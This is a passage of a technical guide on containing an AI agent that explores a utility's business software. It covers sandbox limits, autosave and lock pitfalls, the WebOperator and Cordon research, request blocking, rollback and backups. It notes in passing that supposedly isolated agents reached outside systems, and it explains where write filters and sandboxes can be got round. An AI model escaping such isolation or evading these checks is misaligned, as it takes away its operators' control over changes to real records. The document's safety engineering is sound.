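The map will be wrong if the agent merges controls that behave differently. An open work order and a closed one use the same screen but offer different statuses, and the northern and southern sites may handle the same approval differently. The agent can safely merge controls that only navigate. If a control saves data, the agent should test it separately for each status, site and user role. Exploring the work-order screen in all ten standard statuses adds 189 clicks to the shortened list, or about an hour and a half.

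### What a snapshot cannot restore

A snapshot covers only the virtual machine. VMware gives the example of a snapshot taken while the machine is downloading a file. The download continues, and if somebody then restores the snapshot, the machine's record of how much of the file has arrived no longer matches the server's, and the transfer fails.

A restore can make a mistake harder to repair when the agent is using a remote business service. Suppose the agent sends purchase order 1001 to a real supplier and then restores the machine. The supplier still has the order, but the utility's system no longer has a record that anyone could use to cancel it. The restore also resets the system's order counter, so the next trial produces another order 1001, and the supplier may end up with two different orders under the same number.

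Restoring the virtual machine cannot recall an e-mail that has already left it, and the restore deletes the system's record of sending it. The mail catcher, the stand-ins for suppliers and their logs should therefore be kept outside the virtual machine. The agent's map must also be kept outside, or each restore will erase what the agent has just learned.

Restoring a snapshot doesn't reset physical equipment either. If the agent switches off a real server and then restores the snapshot, the screen may show the server as running while it is off. Broadcom's *Virtual machine snapshot fails* explains that VMware's software can't take a snapshot of a running virtual machine that directly controls a physical expansion card, because it can't freeze the card's state. It can take one when the machine is off, but that snapshot can't bring back an open screen. Liu, Ding and colleagues couldn't reliably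 restore the state of even a virtual graphics card, so they replaced it with a display that exists only in the machine's memory.

Storage can also lie outside the snapshot. VMware doesn't support snapshots of some directly attached disks, or of machines whose operating system connects to network storage by the common iSCSI method. If the utility's database is on such a disk or on a second server, restoring only the application would return it to an earlier state while the database kept its newer records. Dong and colleagues describe the same problem on a single machine, where restoring the files but not the running program leaves the program relying on file contents that no longer exist. The operator has to restore all the parts to the same moment.

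A successful restore is also hard to confirm. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a system that saves a browser together with its running programs. During a restore, the system closes network connections so that each branch can open its own. It then checks that the server responds and that taking a screenshot works. Further tests compare screens and task results before and after the restore. According to the paper, these checks don't prove that the two states are identical, especially if outside services or delayed events are involved.

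The sandbox therefore needs the same closed network as a staging copy. Its operators also have to test that the network is closed, because METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that supposedly isolated agents had reached outside systems in July 2026.

### Software that runs on the vendor's servers

A company can save and restore a system only if it controls the machine the system runs on. Customers can install Maximo on their own servers, so the utility could build a sandbox from its masked staging copy. A fresh installation would be easier to set up, but it would lack the utility's rules and message templates.

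Salesforce's customers can't do this, because the software runs on Salesforce's servers. They can run a browser in a virtual machine, but a snapshot of that machine doesn't include Salesforce's database. If the agent closes a customer's case and restores the snapshot, the browser shows the case as open again, but it is still closed in the database. An agent that trusted the screen would conclude that the restore had worked and keep making permanent changes.

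Some vendors offer practice systems instead, such as the free ServiceNow developer instance that Gupta and colleagues used. According to ServiceNow's *Personal developer instance guide* (2025), each member of the vendor's developer program can have one instance. An agent can use it to learn the standard tables, screens, required fields and error messages without touching any company's records.

A developer instance doesn't contain the company's own settings and business rules. According to ServiceNow's *Understanding PDIs*, customers can't copy them in by cloning their own instance, and they can't clone a developer instance to their own either. ServiceNow also takes back developer instances that nobody has used for about ten days, so the company should store the map elsewhere.

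Resetting a developer instance also takes more work than restoring a snapshot. Gupta and colleagues wrote clean-up functions that search for each task's data and delete it. These functions work if their writer knows in advance what a task creates. An exploring agent presses buttons whose effects nobody has listed, so a clean-up function may miss a record that a hidden workflow created or changed.

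An agent can explore a simulated company without touching the vendor's servers. Era by Eon, the product behind Sadon and colleagues' benchmark, simulates 74 business products, including ServiceNow and Workday. An operator could reset the simulation by generating the same company again. The simulators answer API requests and MCP calls, so an agent can practise finding records across several systems, but it can't learn the screens that employees use.

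A simulator also covers only what its developers have built. Era's version of Amazon's cloud handles 868 (36%) of the 2,403 operations that Amazon publishes for the simulated services. An agent that tried one of the missing operations could wrongly record that the real product doesn't support it. The benchmark doesn't show how accurately the simulators respond to changes, because its gateway blocked every write. Before relying on a simulator to learn what a save does, a company could make the same few changes in the simulator and in a developer instance of the real product, then compare the resulting records.

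## Exploring the live interface without saving

Some companies have no copy worth exploring. The vendor may host the software and offer only a practice instance without the company's own rules, or the staging copy may behave differently from production, as it did for the utility's southern site. A read-only account doesn't always help, because the application may hide the buttons the agent is supposed to map. The agent then has to explore the production interface with an account that can change records.

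The working rule is to open forms and dialogs, read them and leave without saving. On the pump's work order, the agent could open the dialog for changing the status, note the available statuses and press "Cancel". It could also open a blank service request, note the mandatory fields and leave. This works only if the application stores nothing until somebody presses a save button, but many business applications store data earlier.

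### What opening or editing a screen can change

Business Central, Microsoft's accounting and operations software for smaller companies, has no save button. Microsoft's 2022 release note *Auto-save as you work* describes a feature that saves each field as soon as the user moves to another one. Without this feature, which was off by default in upgraded installations, the program saved changes when the user closed the page. According to Microsoft's *Entering data*, the program checks a value only when the user leaves the field. With auto-save on, an agent that types an odd date to see the error message therefore has to leave the field, which would save the date if it turned out to be valid.

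Microsoft's model-driven apps, which include much of its Dynamics 365 sales and service software, save changes automatically as well as through a save button. By default, they save an existing record 30 seconds after a change, according to Microsoft's *Manage behavior settings*, so an agent that fills in a field and waits that long before its next step has written to production. Microsoft's *Form OnSave event (Client API reference) in model-driven apps* lists other triggers, including the "Refresh" button and leaving a form that has unsaved changes. Microsoft's *Understand AutoSave* adds that custom buttons built with Power Fx, Microsoft's formula language, save the form by default before running their own commands. Each save also runs any workflows tied to saving, according to Microsoft's *Disable auto-save for a form or organization*. An agent that changes a priority just to see the options,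 then clicks a link to leave the form, could therefore save the change and start a workflow.

Opening a record for editing can lock it. In SAP applications that use drafts, choosing "Edit" copies the record to a draft in the database and locks the original for 15 minutes by default, according to SAP's *Understanding the Draft Concept*. An untouched draft stays for 28 days unless somebody discards it. Drafts help an agent map the interface because it can enter values, read the error messages and discard the draft without changing the original. But if the agent picks the work order for a burst main, the dispatcher can't edit that order while it is locked.

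Maximo also has an optional lock. Robbins (2017), in *How 7.6 Reduces the Risk of a Record Refresh Error*, describes an "Edit" button that administrators can add to keep other users from editing the same record. Scheduled jobs and interfaces ignore this lock. Maximo writes no log entry when a user sets or releases it, so the logs wouldn't show if the agent had held up a dispatcher for ten minutes. Current locks appear in the MAXRECORDLOCK table, so a program with read-only access to the database could check after each screen that the agent has left none behind.

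Opening a blank form can use up a record number. By default, ServiceNow generates a number whenever a user starts a new record, and leaves a gap in the sequence if the user doesn't save it. ServiceNow's *Prevent numbering gaps* describes a setting that waits to assign the number until the user saves, although a failed save still uses one up. Gaps in incident numbers are mostly harmless, but an auditor may ask about missing invoice numbers.

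Even viewing a record can change it. In Salesforce, each lead (a possible customer) has a field that shows whether its owner has viewed it. An agent that opens new leads through a salesperson's account could mark them as viewed, and the salesperson might then overlook them. Giving the agent its own account should prevent this.

An agent can also change data by accident through keyboard shortcuts. In Maximo, Ctrl+Alt+S saves the record and Ctrl+Alt+A is the shortcut for changing its status. IBM lists two functions for Ctrl+Alt+L, which normally switches edit mode on or off but assigns labour in the Assignment Manager application. Single-letter shortcuts are even riskier. A Council of Europe list of shortcuts for a document-management program includes O for checking out a document and R for promoting it to the next stage of its lifecycle. If an agent typed "rotor" in that program while the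 cursor was outside the search box, it could promote a document twice.

### How WebOperator judges a click

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent that estimates the risk of each action from what the browser shows. The agent uses tree search, which means it keeps a list of untried actions from the pages it has seen, picks a promising one, and returns to an earlier page when a path fails. It is designed to complete tasks, but an agent that maps a system also has to try a control, go back and try another.

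The method distinguishes between temporary and persistent state. Temporary state belongs to the open page and includes the scroll position, open tabs and a ticked box on an unsaved form. Persistent state includes the data on the server and the cookies in the browser. An action that changes only temporary state counts as safe, and one that changes persistent state counts as destructive. Moving a planned date therefore counts as destructive, even if the agent could move it back.

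Each turn has these steps:

1. GPT-4o proposes up to three actions for the current page. The program rejects impossible ones, such as clicking a disabled button, and merges duplicates. The model scores each action by how much it would advance the task.
2. The first check sorts the actions before the agent carries any of them out. A click on anything other than a button counts as safe. So does a click on a button that opens a pop-up, or on one with a label such as "back", "search", "refresh" or "export". Clicking any other button counts as potentially destructive, and so does pressing Enter after filling in a field.
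3. The program chooses an action and generally leaves the potentially destructive ones until last.
4. If the chosen action belongs to an earlier page, the program returns to that page.
5. The program carries out the action and looks at which requests the browser sent. If they were all GET requests, it treats the action as harmless. A POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE request confirms the action as destructive.
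6. After a destructive action, the program drops all earlier pages and continues from the current one, because the earlier pages may no longer match the data.

Some earlier search agents returned to a page by resetting the website and repeating every step. WebOperator instead looks for pages it can open directly by address. These pages must stay the same when reloaded and have a different address from the page before. To get back to a half-completed form, the agent opens the nearest such page and repeats only the remaining steps.

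The agent rehearses this return in a second browser tab. At each step, it compares the page with a stored description, looking mainly at the element it used there and the elements nearby. If a page doesn't match, the agent closes the second tab and gives up on that action. If every page matches, it closes the first tab and continues in the second.

### What the benchmark measured

Dihan and colleagues tested WebOperator on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites that include a shop, a forum, GitLab and a program for managing an online store. With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the 812 tasks, compared with 37.2% for the best earlier tree-search agent in the comparison using the same model. In about 40% of its successful runs, it returned to an earlier page at least once. These results are from 2025 and used a model that was already ageing. A current model would presumably complete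 far more tasks with or without the search.

The researchers also added the parts one after the other on a subset of 155 tasks.

| Version of the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One proposed action per step, no search | 74 |
| Several checked and varied proposals per step | 85 |
| The same with simple tree search | 80 |
| Handling of destructive actions and stable addresses added | 80 |
| Choice of action by type and situation added | 91 |
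| Rehearsal in a second tab added | 93 |

Simple tree search made the agent slightly worse. The largest gain after that came from choosing actions by type and situation, which includes postponing risky ones. The second tab added only two completed tasks, too few to mean much. All these figures count completed tasks, but a company would want to know how many records the agent changed by mistake.

The second check confirmed only about 37% of the actions that the first check flagged as destructive, so nearly two in three warnings were false alarms. This rate doesn't measure how many destructive actions the first check missed. If a fifth of the utility's 8,000 controls write data, and the first check missed one in twenty of those, the agent would make 80 changes that it had expected to be safe. The second check is also approximate. It counts a search sent by POST as destructive, and a deletion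 through an ordinary link, like those Google's Web Accelerator triggered, as harmless.

### Why these checks are not enough in production

The second check runs only after the browser has sent a request. If the agent closes the pump order, the check correctly classes the click as destructive, but the work order is already closed and the search continues from there. Dropping the earlier pages keeps the search consistent but does not undo any changes on the server.

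Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can miss unusual interactions and so allow irreversible changes. They describe the second tab as a backup, but it protects only the search, since both tabs use the same login and server. If the path back to a page includes opening a blank ServiceNow form, each rehearsal can use up another record number.

The assumption that links and checkboxes are safe also fails in the products described above:

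| Action | First check | Documented effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ticking a checkbox in Business Central and moving on | Safe | Can save the new value immediately |
| Clicking a link on a changed form in a model-driven app | Safe | Saves the form and runs workflows tied to saving |
| Pressing "Refresh" in a model-driven app | Safe | Triggers the form's save event |
| Pressing "Edit" in an SAP application with drafts | Potentially destructive | Creates a draft and locks the record |

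Delayed saves can also cause errors in the second check. Suppose the agent changes a priority, reads the page for 30 seconds and then clicks the link to the pump's history just as the automatic save goes out. The program may attribute the save to the link. The map would then wrongly list opening the history as an action that changes the work order, and changing the priority on the form as harmless.

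Whether an agent can safely return to a page through its address also depends on the product. IBM warns that if a user pastes a Maximo address containing a session ID into a second tab, the server ends the session in the first tab, and the user can lose data there. An agent rehearsing in a second tab could therefore lose the original page. IBM gives another form of address that works in several tabs. In SAP applications, opening the address of a record that has an unfinished draft brings up a dialog with options to resume or discard the draft, according to SAP's *Draft Handling*. Serena Software's *About Record Locks* describes a workflow product that shows a lock message when a user opens the same item for editing in a second window. Oracle's *Configuring Multiple Tab Browsing* explains that Siebel, Oracle's customer-management software, doesn't allow several tabs by default. Extra tabs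 also add to the server's load. According to IBM, each Maximo tab needs its own session, which uses a significant amount of memory.

The largest difference is that researchers can reset WebArena after a bad run. A company that could reset its system as easily would already have a sandbox. Dihan and colleagues also tried WebOperator on real public websites, where it completed 82 of 129 tasks. But visitors mostly look things up on these sites, which included a dictionary, a recipe collection and Google Search, so the result is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a company's records.

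### Refusing write requests in the browser

The most useful change is to run the second check earlier, before the request leaves the computer. Playwright, a software library for controlling browsers, makes this possible. Playwright's *Network* explains that a program can register a handler that receives each request before the browser's network software processes it. The handler can pass the request on, refuse it, or answer it without contacting the server. Playwright also supports separate handlers for GET and POST requests.

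The utility could use such a handler to refuse every POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE request except known searches. When the agent presses "Save", the handler would refuse the request, tell the agent, and log the request's content and the control that triggered it. As with a gateway, the log can help build the map, and somebody has to add exceptions for other harmless POST requests.

The handler has three gaps that its operator needs to close:

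- Playwright calls the handler only for the first request in a chain of redirects, and the browser follows the rest on its own. A link could pass the check and then redirect to an address that deletes a record.
- Service workers, which are background scripts that a website installs in the browser, can send requests that the handler doesn't see. Playwright has a setting that blocks them.
- WebSockets, which are lasting connections that some applications use to save changes, need a separate handler.

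A gateway outside the browser should apply the same rules, in case the agent gets around the handler by starting another browser.

Refusing write requests also doesn't stop changes the server makes in response to a GET. If ServiceNow reserves a number or Salesforce clears an unread mark when a page loads, the handler won't prevent it. An app may also retry an automatic save that the handler refused. Microsoft's apps keep the changed value in the form and wait longer after an error before trying again. The agent should therefore discard its entries before leaving a form, and the operator should close the browser before switching the handler off.

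### A list of allowed controls

WebOperator treats a control as safe unless its check flags it. In production, it is better to do the opposite and let the agent use only controls that someone has put on a list. For the pump's work order, the list might contain the tabs, the search box, the link to the history, the button that opens the status dialog, and the dialog's "Cancel" button. It would leave out the controls for saving, editing and creating records.

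The program that carries out the agent's clicks should enforce the list. It should identify each control by its screen and its ID in the page's code, because labels and shortcuts can mean different things on different screens. WebOperator's action set has no general command for pressing keys, which rules out most accidental shortcuts. A mapping agent could also do without one, but it would still need to type in search boxes, so the program should first confirm that the cursor is in the right box.

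If the utility first merges repeated menus, screens and links, about 3,160 controls remain. At ten seconds each, a person would need nearly nine hours to decide which ones belong on the list, and longer if some require checking the documentation. A sensible first list could contain only navigation controls, and the person could add others after the agent reports what it found. The map should include the controls that aren't on the list, marked as untested.

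### A test record in the live system

Some effects only appear after a save. To observe them in production, the utility could create a test record, such as an asset named TEST-PUMP that doesn't physically exist, with one work order for it. The order would include no parts and list an internal mailbox as the contractor's address. The request handler could then allow writes that change only this order. It would have to read each request in full, because a single request can contain changes to several records.

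The agent could now change the test order's priority, save it and see which other fields change. However, the business rules will still apply to the test order. If the utility has an escalation for overdue orders, it may e-mail a supervisor about the fictitious pump. The order will also appear in counts and reports unless somebody excludes it. The people who handle such orders should know about it before the agent starts.

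The agent also learns less from a harmless test record. An order without parts will never lead to a purchase requisition, so the agent can't learn from it that approval affects purchasing. If the utility adds a part for direct purchase, it will get a real requisition, which somebody in purchasing must stop before it becomes an order to the supplier. Reading past records is usually a better way to find effects like this.

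The agent should not use irreversible controls, even on test records. Each trial would use up a test order, and many of these orders would stay in the history permanently, as happened to the company in Apyana's account. System-wide settings are also unsuitable for trials, because their effects can't be limited to a test record.

### Approving each new kind of write

A person should approve each kind of write before the agent first sends it. The person needs to see the screen, the control, the record and the full request, since a button's label may not reveal everything it sends. After approval, the handler can allow the same kind of write on the test record without asking again.

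Two requests are of the same kind if they go to the same address, perform the same operation and change the same fields on the same type of record. For the status field, the new value must also match, because putting an order on hold and closing it differ only in that value. If the utility's 1,600 writing controls produced 100 kinds of request, people would have 100 decisions to make. That is few enough for them to read each request properly, which is the main condition for approvals to be useful.

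The handler should refuse the request, log it and have the agent discard its changes. Holding the request open while waiting for the decision could let the session expire and would prolong any lock on the record. A person can review the log once a day, and the agent can repeat the approved trials in its next session. Before each repeated trial, the program should save the test record's current values so that the operator can restore them if the write does more than expected.

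## Recovering when something has been written

An agent can change data on purpose, by trying approved writes on a test record, or by accident, if a filter mistakes one of its writes for a search. In both cases, the options afterwards depend largely on what the company set up beforehand. The company can hold back the effects of a write until somebody has checked them, save the earlier state and restore it, or prepare actions that compensate for a change.

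Suppose the agent approves the pump work order. The approval reserves a seal, leads to a purchase requisition for another part, and triggers an email to the contractor.

### Holding effects back

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, extend the all-or-nothing idea of a database transaction to everything an agent does during a task. Cordon, a research prototype from June 2026, sits between the agent and its tools and works like this:

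1. When the agent calls a tool, Cordon records the call and links its result to whatever the agent later makes from it, such as a summary or a message.
2. Cordon applies changes to local files in a "shadow" copy. The agent sees its own changes there, while the real files stay as they were.
3. It puts outgoing actions, such as messages and requests to other services, in an outbox without sending them.
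4. It checks the results, changes and waiting actions together.
5. If they pass, it writes the changes to the real files and sends the approved actions. Otherwise, it discards both.

Cordon may complete a transaction only if the task as a whole fits the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy. Every outgoing action must also still be in the outbox, and every local change must still be undoable. If Cordon crashes while sending, it resends an action only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt failed. Otherwise, it records the action for audit or compensation.

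Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which the danger came from a combination of steps, such as reading a password and later sending a summary that contained it. Without protection, all 45 harmful effects went through. Defences modelled on existing ones, such as rules for single tools and filters on outgoing text, stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the cases around the risks that Cordon checks for, so this result is weak evidence about other risks. When somebody had to approve the risky actions, tasks took 31 seconds on average, compared with 26 without Cordon.

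For the pump order, this protection would prevent the agent from mapping what the approval does. A work order is a record in another system, so Cordon would have to hold the approval itself in the outbox. Maximo would never receive it, so the agent would not see the reservation or the requisition. The agent would learn only what the request contains, which it could also learn from a gateway that refuses writes.

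To learn more, the utility would have to hold back the effects later in the process. It could let Maximo approve a test order but have the mail server hold any message that mentions the order's number until a person releases it. Purchasing could hold the requisition before it becomes an order to the supplier. The seal would still be reserved, though, and a technician might need it.

### Restoring a saved state

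The agent can also save the record before changing it and write the saved values back afterwards, but this can overwrite changes other people made in between. Suppose it saves the pump order and moves the planned date from 12 March to 19 March. Meanwhile the leak gets worse, and a dispatcher raises the priority from 3 to 1. When the agent restores the saved record, the date goes back to 12 March, but the priority also goes back to 3. No error message appears, and the dispatcher has no reason to check the order.

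Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with text files. They compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit on four versions of a file with different characters and line endings, and the results were the same for all four.

| What a colleague changed after the agent | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original file returns | Original file returns | Original file returns |
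| A different paragraph | Colleague's work disappears | File stays as it is | Agent's edit disappears, colleague's work stays |
| The same line | Colleague's work disappears | File stays as it is | File stays as it is |

A conditional restore compares the current record with the version the agent wrote. If they differ, it changes nothing and leaves the decision to a person. On the pump order, the new priority would stop the restore, so the date would stay wrong until somebody corrected it.

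A three-way merge compares the version before the agent's change, the version the agent left and the current version. If only the agent changed a field, the merge restores the old value. If only somebody else changed it, the new value stays. If both did, a person decides. On the pump order, the date would return to 12 March and the priority would stay at 1. But a merge can't account for dependencies between fields. If the dispatcher raised the priority because the date had slipped to 19 March, the merged order would keep a priority that no longer makes sense.

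In a database, a single command can both check a value and restore it, for example "set this order's date back to 12 March if it is still 19 March". Waghmare and Sufi tested such commands in SQLite, a small database program. The commands restored the agent's record even when somebody had since edited a different record. If somebody had edited the same record, the commands found no match and left the newer value in place. An ordinary rollback failed because the tool had already made the change permanent by the time it replied.

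Another SQLite test shows that comparing the data before and after is not enough to confirm that an undo did no harm. An agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the undo step deleted the table. The database then matched its original state, but the colleague's row was gone.

In Git, the usual undo command goes back one version. This worked after an ordinary change, but if a contributor had recorded a newer version in the meantime, the command removed that version from the history and left the agent's in place. An undo on the pump order should therefore reverse a specified change rather than whichever change came last. The Git command also failed to restore Git's markers for an unfinished merge.

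Unsaved work is even easier to lose. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's reopen-tab command. Chromium and Firefox restored text in plain text boxes. Safari did so only if the page had stored a copy in the browser's persistent storage. None of the three recovered an unsaved draft from a rich-text editor. An agent exploring in an employee's browser could therefore destroy a half-written repair report by closing a tab.

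All these tests used small local examples and made changes one at a time in a fixed order. They show that such losses can happen, but not how often, and they don't cover two people saving at the same instant.

Reports from real use describe similar losses. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects public reports about recovery in 38 systems that run agents, most of them for programming. One user of the coding tool Aider reversed a bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes with it. In Kilo Code, another coding tool, the revert function undid the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents. Of 15 reports about rollback, only one described a full recovery. Most of the evidence comes from GitHub issues, which people file when something breaks, so these counts don't show how often rollback fails.

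### Compensating for a change

If restoring a record is impossible or would erase other people's work, a new action can compensate for the old one. Garcia-Molina and Salem described this approach for databases in 1987. Because a long transaction can block other users, they proposed splitting it into short ones that each take effect immediately and have a compensating action. They called the sequence a saga. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first.

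A programmer who writes a saga knows the steps in advance, but an agent chooses them as it goes. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, therefore build the sequence from a log:

1. A program intercepts every tool call and records its inputs, its result and whether it succeeded.
2. If a call fails, the program retries it when the fault looks temporary, and otherwise asks a language model for an alternative.
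3. If that fails too, the program works out from the log which actions depended on which, and puts them in reverse order.
4. For each action, it looks up the compensating tool, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Developers can name these pairs in the agent's settings or in the tool's MCP description. If they haven't, a language model guesses.
5. It takes the necessary details, such as a booking reference, from the log and calls the compensating tool.
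6. It tells the agent what it has undone, so that the agent can continue from there.

The order matters for the pump too, because the agent has to reverse the approval before it can cancel the work order.

Perera and colleagues added three tests with faults that the agent's instructions did not mention, and ran each test three times. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in eight of nine runs, while the same kind of agent with written recovery instructions instead of RAC succeeded in three. One test required actual compensation. The agent had to book three flights, but the third booking always failed, so it then had to cancel the first two. RAC managed this in two of three runs with Gemini and in none with the more capable GPT-5.4. The samples are tiny, but they give little reason to rely on a model to find the right compensating actions, so a company should write down the pairs of actions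 and compensating actions itself.

RAC also assumes that a tool has no side effects if it can't find a compensating tool. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless actions, such as printing text on the screen, have no opposite. An exploring agent should instead treat such a tool as risky, because closing a work order has no opposite either, and RAC would skip it as harmless.

The log is also incomplete because it contains only the agent's own calls. The table shows what it would miss if the agent created and approved a test order for the pump.

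| Event | In the agent's log | Possible compensation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent creates the order | Yes | Cancel it, which leaves a history record |
| The agent approves the order | Yes | Return it to "waiting for approval" |
| Maximo reserves the seal | No | Release the reservation if it remains |
| A scheduled task creates a requisition | No | Cancel the requisition |
| Maximo e-mails the contractor | No | Send a correction |

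RAC would compensate for the first two events and report success. Before allowing such a trial, somebody therefore has to list each control's known effects and add a compensating action for each effect. Reading past records, as described earlier, can supply much of that list.

Compensation can fail, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. If a technician reports an hour of work on the approved order before the agent reverses the approval, Maximo no longer allows anyone to cancel the order. As published, RAC stops at the first compensation that fails and reports the error, so a person has to deal with the remaining steps.

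### When the confirmation goes missing

Sometimes the agent doesn't know whether there is anything to undo. For example, the connection may drop after it asks Maximo to create a test order but before it gets a reply. If the agent tries again, the utility may end up with two orders.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this fault in 12 simulated business tasks, including payments and support tickets. The server carried out the write, but the confirmation never reached the agent. When the agents simply retried, two small models caused duplicates in 53% of trials, and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash in 66%.

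The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same on every retry so that the server can recognise a repeat. It helps only if the server checks it. Sah and colleagues tested Gemini and another commercial model, GLM-5.2, on 12 tasks, only three of which used a server that checked keys. The keys raised the recovery rate from 21% to 33%, counting only tasks that the agent could complete without the fault. When the team added key support to all 12 tasks, the rate rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared.

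Restoring the agent itself to an earlier point can defeat this protection, because the agent may then build a slightly different request, which the server treats as new. The program that sends the agent's requests should therefore store each request with its key and resend both unchanged. If a system doesn't support keys, the agent can put a unique trial number in the description of every test order and search for that number before trying again.

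Writes that stop halfway are harder to repair. Sah and colleagues interrupted the write itself in four tasks, and the agent never recovered by retrying. Checking the state first helped in only one task, where the agent could see which part already existed and had a way to complete the rest.

### Where undo ends

None of these methods can undo an e-mail that a contractor has already read. A refund returns the money after a payment has settled, but the original payment stays in both companies' accounting records and the bank may keep its fee. If the agent switches off a pump through a connected control system and a tank runs dry, switching the pump back on doesn't refill the tank.

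Rules that have already run are harder to notice, like the ServiceNow workflow that lowered a user's security clearance. In the pump example, returning the order to "waiting for approval" may leave the requisition in purchasing. The agent would first have to know that the requisition exists, and would then need separate permission to cancel it.

Research has paid little attention to how agents can undo what they write. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) sorted 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27 offered any rollback mechanism. Those 27 cover three kinds of rollback: correcting the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world, which is the rarest. The survey covers research on agents' memory, so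 it doesn't show how many business products have an undo function.

Products for running agents seem to have the same gap. Hapuarachchi, who also co-wrote the RAC paper, found that none of the 38 products could compensate for an agent's effects on outside systems, though two could clean up their own writes after a failure. The most useful recovery tool in the public reports was a log of what the agent had done. Of the 25 reports about logs, seven described a full recovery and none described a complete failure, because people could use the log to find and repair the fault.

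### What business systems could offer

Only Maximo knows that an approval has led to a requisition, so Maximo is in the best position to reverse both. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, a paper already available in October 2026, argue that business systems should offer agents this kind of help. They call everything a task reads and writes its footprint, and want outside systems to help track it in five ways:

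- The system accepts a transaction identifier from the agent, passes it on to every process that the request triggers, and can reverse everything that carries it.
- Writes stay provisional until the agent confirms them, or else come with a compensating action.
- The agent can make a write conditional on the data it has read.
- Each operation declares whether it only reads, whether repeating it is safe, and which operation reverses it.
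- The system offers cheap branches, so that each agent can experiment on a private version and merge the result later.

With such a system, the agent could approve the pump order under identifier 71. Maximo would attach 71 to the reservation, the requisition and the e-mail, and keep all three provisional. The agent could read them, record them in its map and then cancel 71. This would close the gap in RAC's log and let the agent see the effects that Cordon would prevent.

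To support provisional writes, vendors would have to rebuild software they designed for people, who make few requests and intend most of them to take effect. The utility's purchasing system and its supplier's system would have to recognize the same identifiers, and no common standard for this exists. An agent's task can last for hours, and a provisional reservation would make the seal unavailable for a real repair all that time. If the system cancelled provisional writes after ten minutes, it might also cancel legitimate work. Mraz and colleagues list these last two problems among their open questions. Existing database branches also don't include the application around the database.

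The paper's experiments don't test the five proposals. Mraz and colleagues had groups of agents work in parallel on four programming tasks, and the agents overwrote each other's files and relied on outdated code. For one task, a model revised the plan to account for the missed dependencies. The new plan succeeded and was 1.23 times as fast as doing the steps one by one. This supports tracking what agents read and write, but programmers can already undo mistakes with Git, and most business systems have nothing comparable.

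MCP could carry some of this information sooner, because the annotation Perera and colleagues propose would add the compensating tool's name to MCP's existing hints.

### Checking the backups first

Until business systems offer more ways to recover, a backup is the last resort for repairing damage to stored data. The utility should answer four questions before the agent's first session.

**Where are the backups?** At least one copy should be outside the system it protects, under a different account. PocketOS lost its recent backups because they were on the same volume as the database. The utility should also check that its backups include attachments and configuration, and that they are kept for longer than a mistake might go unnoticed.

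The utility should name a person who can restore data and will be available while the agent works, as well as a deputy. If the vendor hosts the system, the utility needs to know whether it can restore data itself or has to ask the vendor, and whether the vendor can restore a single record or only all the data at once.

Only a rehearsal can reliably show how long a restore takes. An administrator should restore the latest backup to a separate server, time the process, and look up a few known work orders there. A separate server is also useful in a real emergency. Suppose the last backup dates from 2 a.m., the agent closes the wrong order at 3 p.m., and 30 employees have each saved ten changes an hour since 8 a.m. Restoring the whole database would erase 2,100 changes to repair one. It is better to copy only the affected fields back from the separate server, after checking that nobody has changed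 them since the agent did. If the software doesn't allow edits to a closed order, the vendor may have to help.

Before the agent starts, an administrator should check that it cannot delete the backups. To test this, the administrator should create a dummy backup and try to delete it with the agent's account, and then with every other key stored on the agent's computer. If any attempt succeeds, the administrator should remove that right or key before the agent starts.

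## Checking what changed and how much was found

After each session, the utility has to find out what the agent altered so that it can restore those records. It also has to judge whether the map is complete enough to use, because an agent can avoid doing harm by exploring very little.

### Comparing the data before and after

The most direct check is to save a copy of the data before the session, save another afterwards and list the differences. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) grades agents this way on replicas of Slack, Google Calendar and two other office services. It matches the rows of each table by primary key, an identifier that stays the same when other fields change. A row is new if its key appears only in the later copy, deleted if its key appears only in the earlier copy, and modified if its key appears in both but the contents differ. The run fails if the copies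 differ in any way the task didn't require, except in fields the researchers ignore, such as the time of the last update.

The list of expected changes is short when an agent is exploring. After a read-only session, it should include little more than traces of the agent's login. In a staging copy, it should also include the agent's test records and the known effects of its trials.

In production, employees keep working while the agent explores. If 30 people each save ten changes an hour, an eight-hour session will show about 2,400 changes that have nothing to do with the agent. The utility can separate them in these steps:

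1. Before the session, save all tables as they stand at a single moment, and note the time and the messages waiting in each outgoing queue.
2. Let the agent work under its own user account, with a gateway that logs every request.
3. After the session, wait until every scheduled job that could react to a change has run. Some jobs, such as those that send reminders, may run only at night.
4. Save the tables again and list the new, deleted and modified rows.
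5. Set aside changes that the system's history attributes to employees, unless they affect a record that the agent also touched.
6. Set aside changes that scheduled jobs make every day. A comparison over the same hours on a day without the agent shows which these are.
7. Have a person explain every change that remains.

Filtering by the agent's user account alone would miss some of its effects, because business rules and scheduled jobs often run under a system account. Suppose the list has 2,460 changes, with 2,400 under employees' accounts, 57 under the system account and three under the agent's. All but two of the system account's changes also occur on ordinary days. Those two are a reservation and a purchase requisition that appeared within two minutes of the agent's approval of a work order. The agent probably caused them too, which brings its total to five changes.

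The comparison also shows only the net result. If the agent moves a planned date and then moves it back, or creates an order and then deletes it, the two copies match. The system's change history may have recorded these intermediate changes if it covers the affected table.

### Looking outside the database

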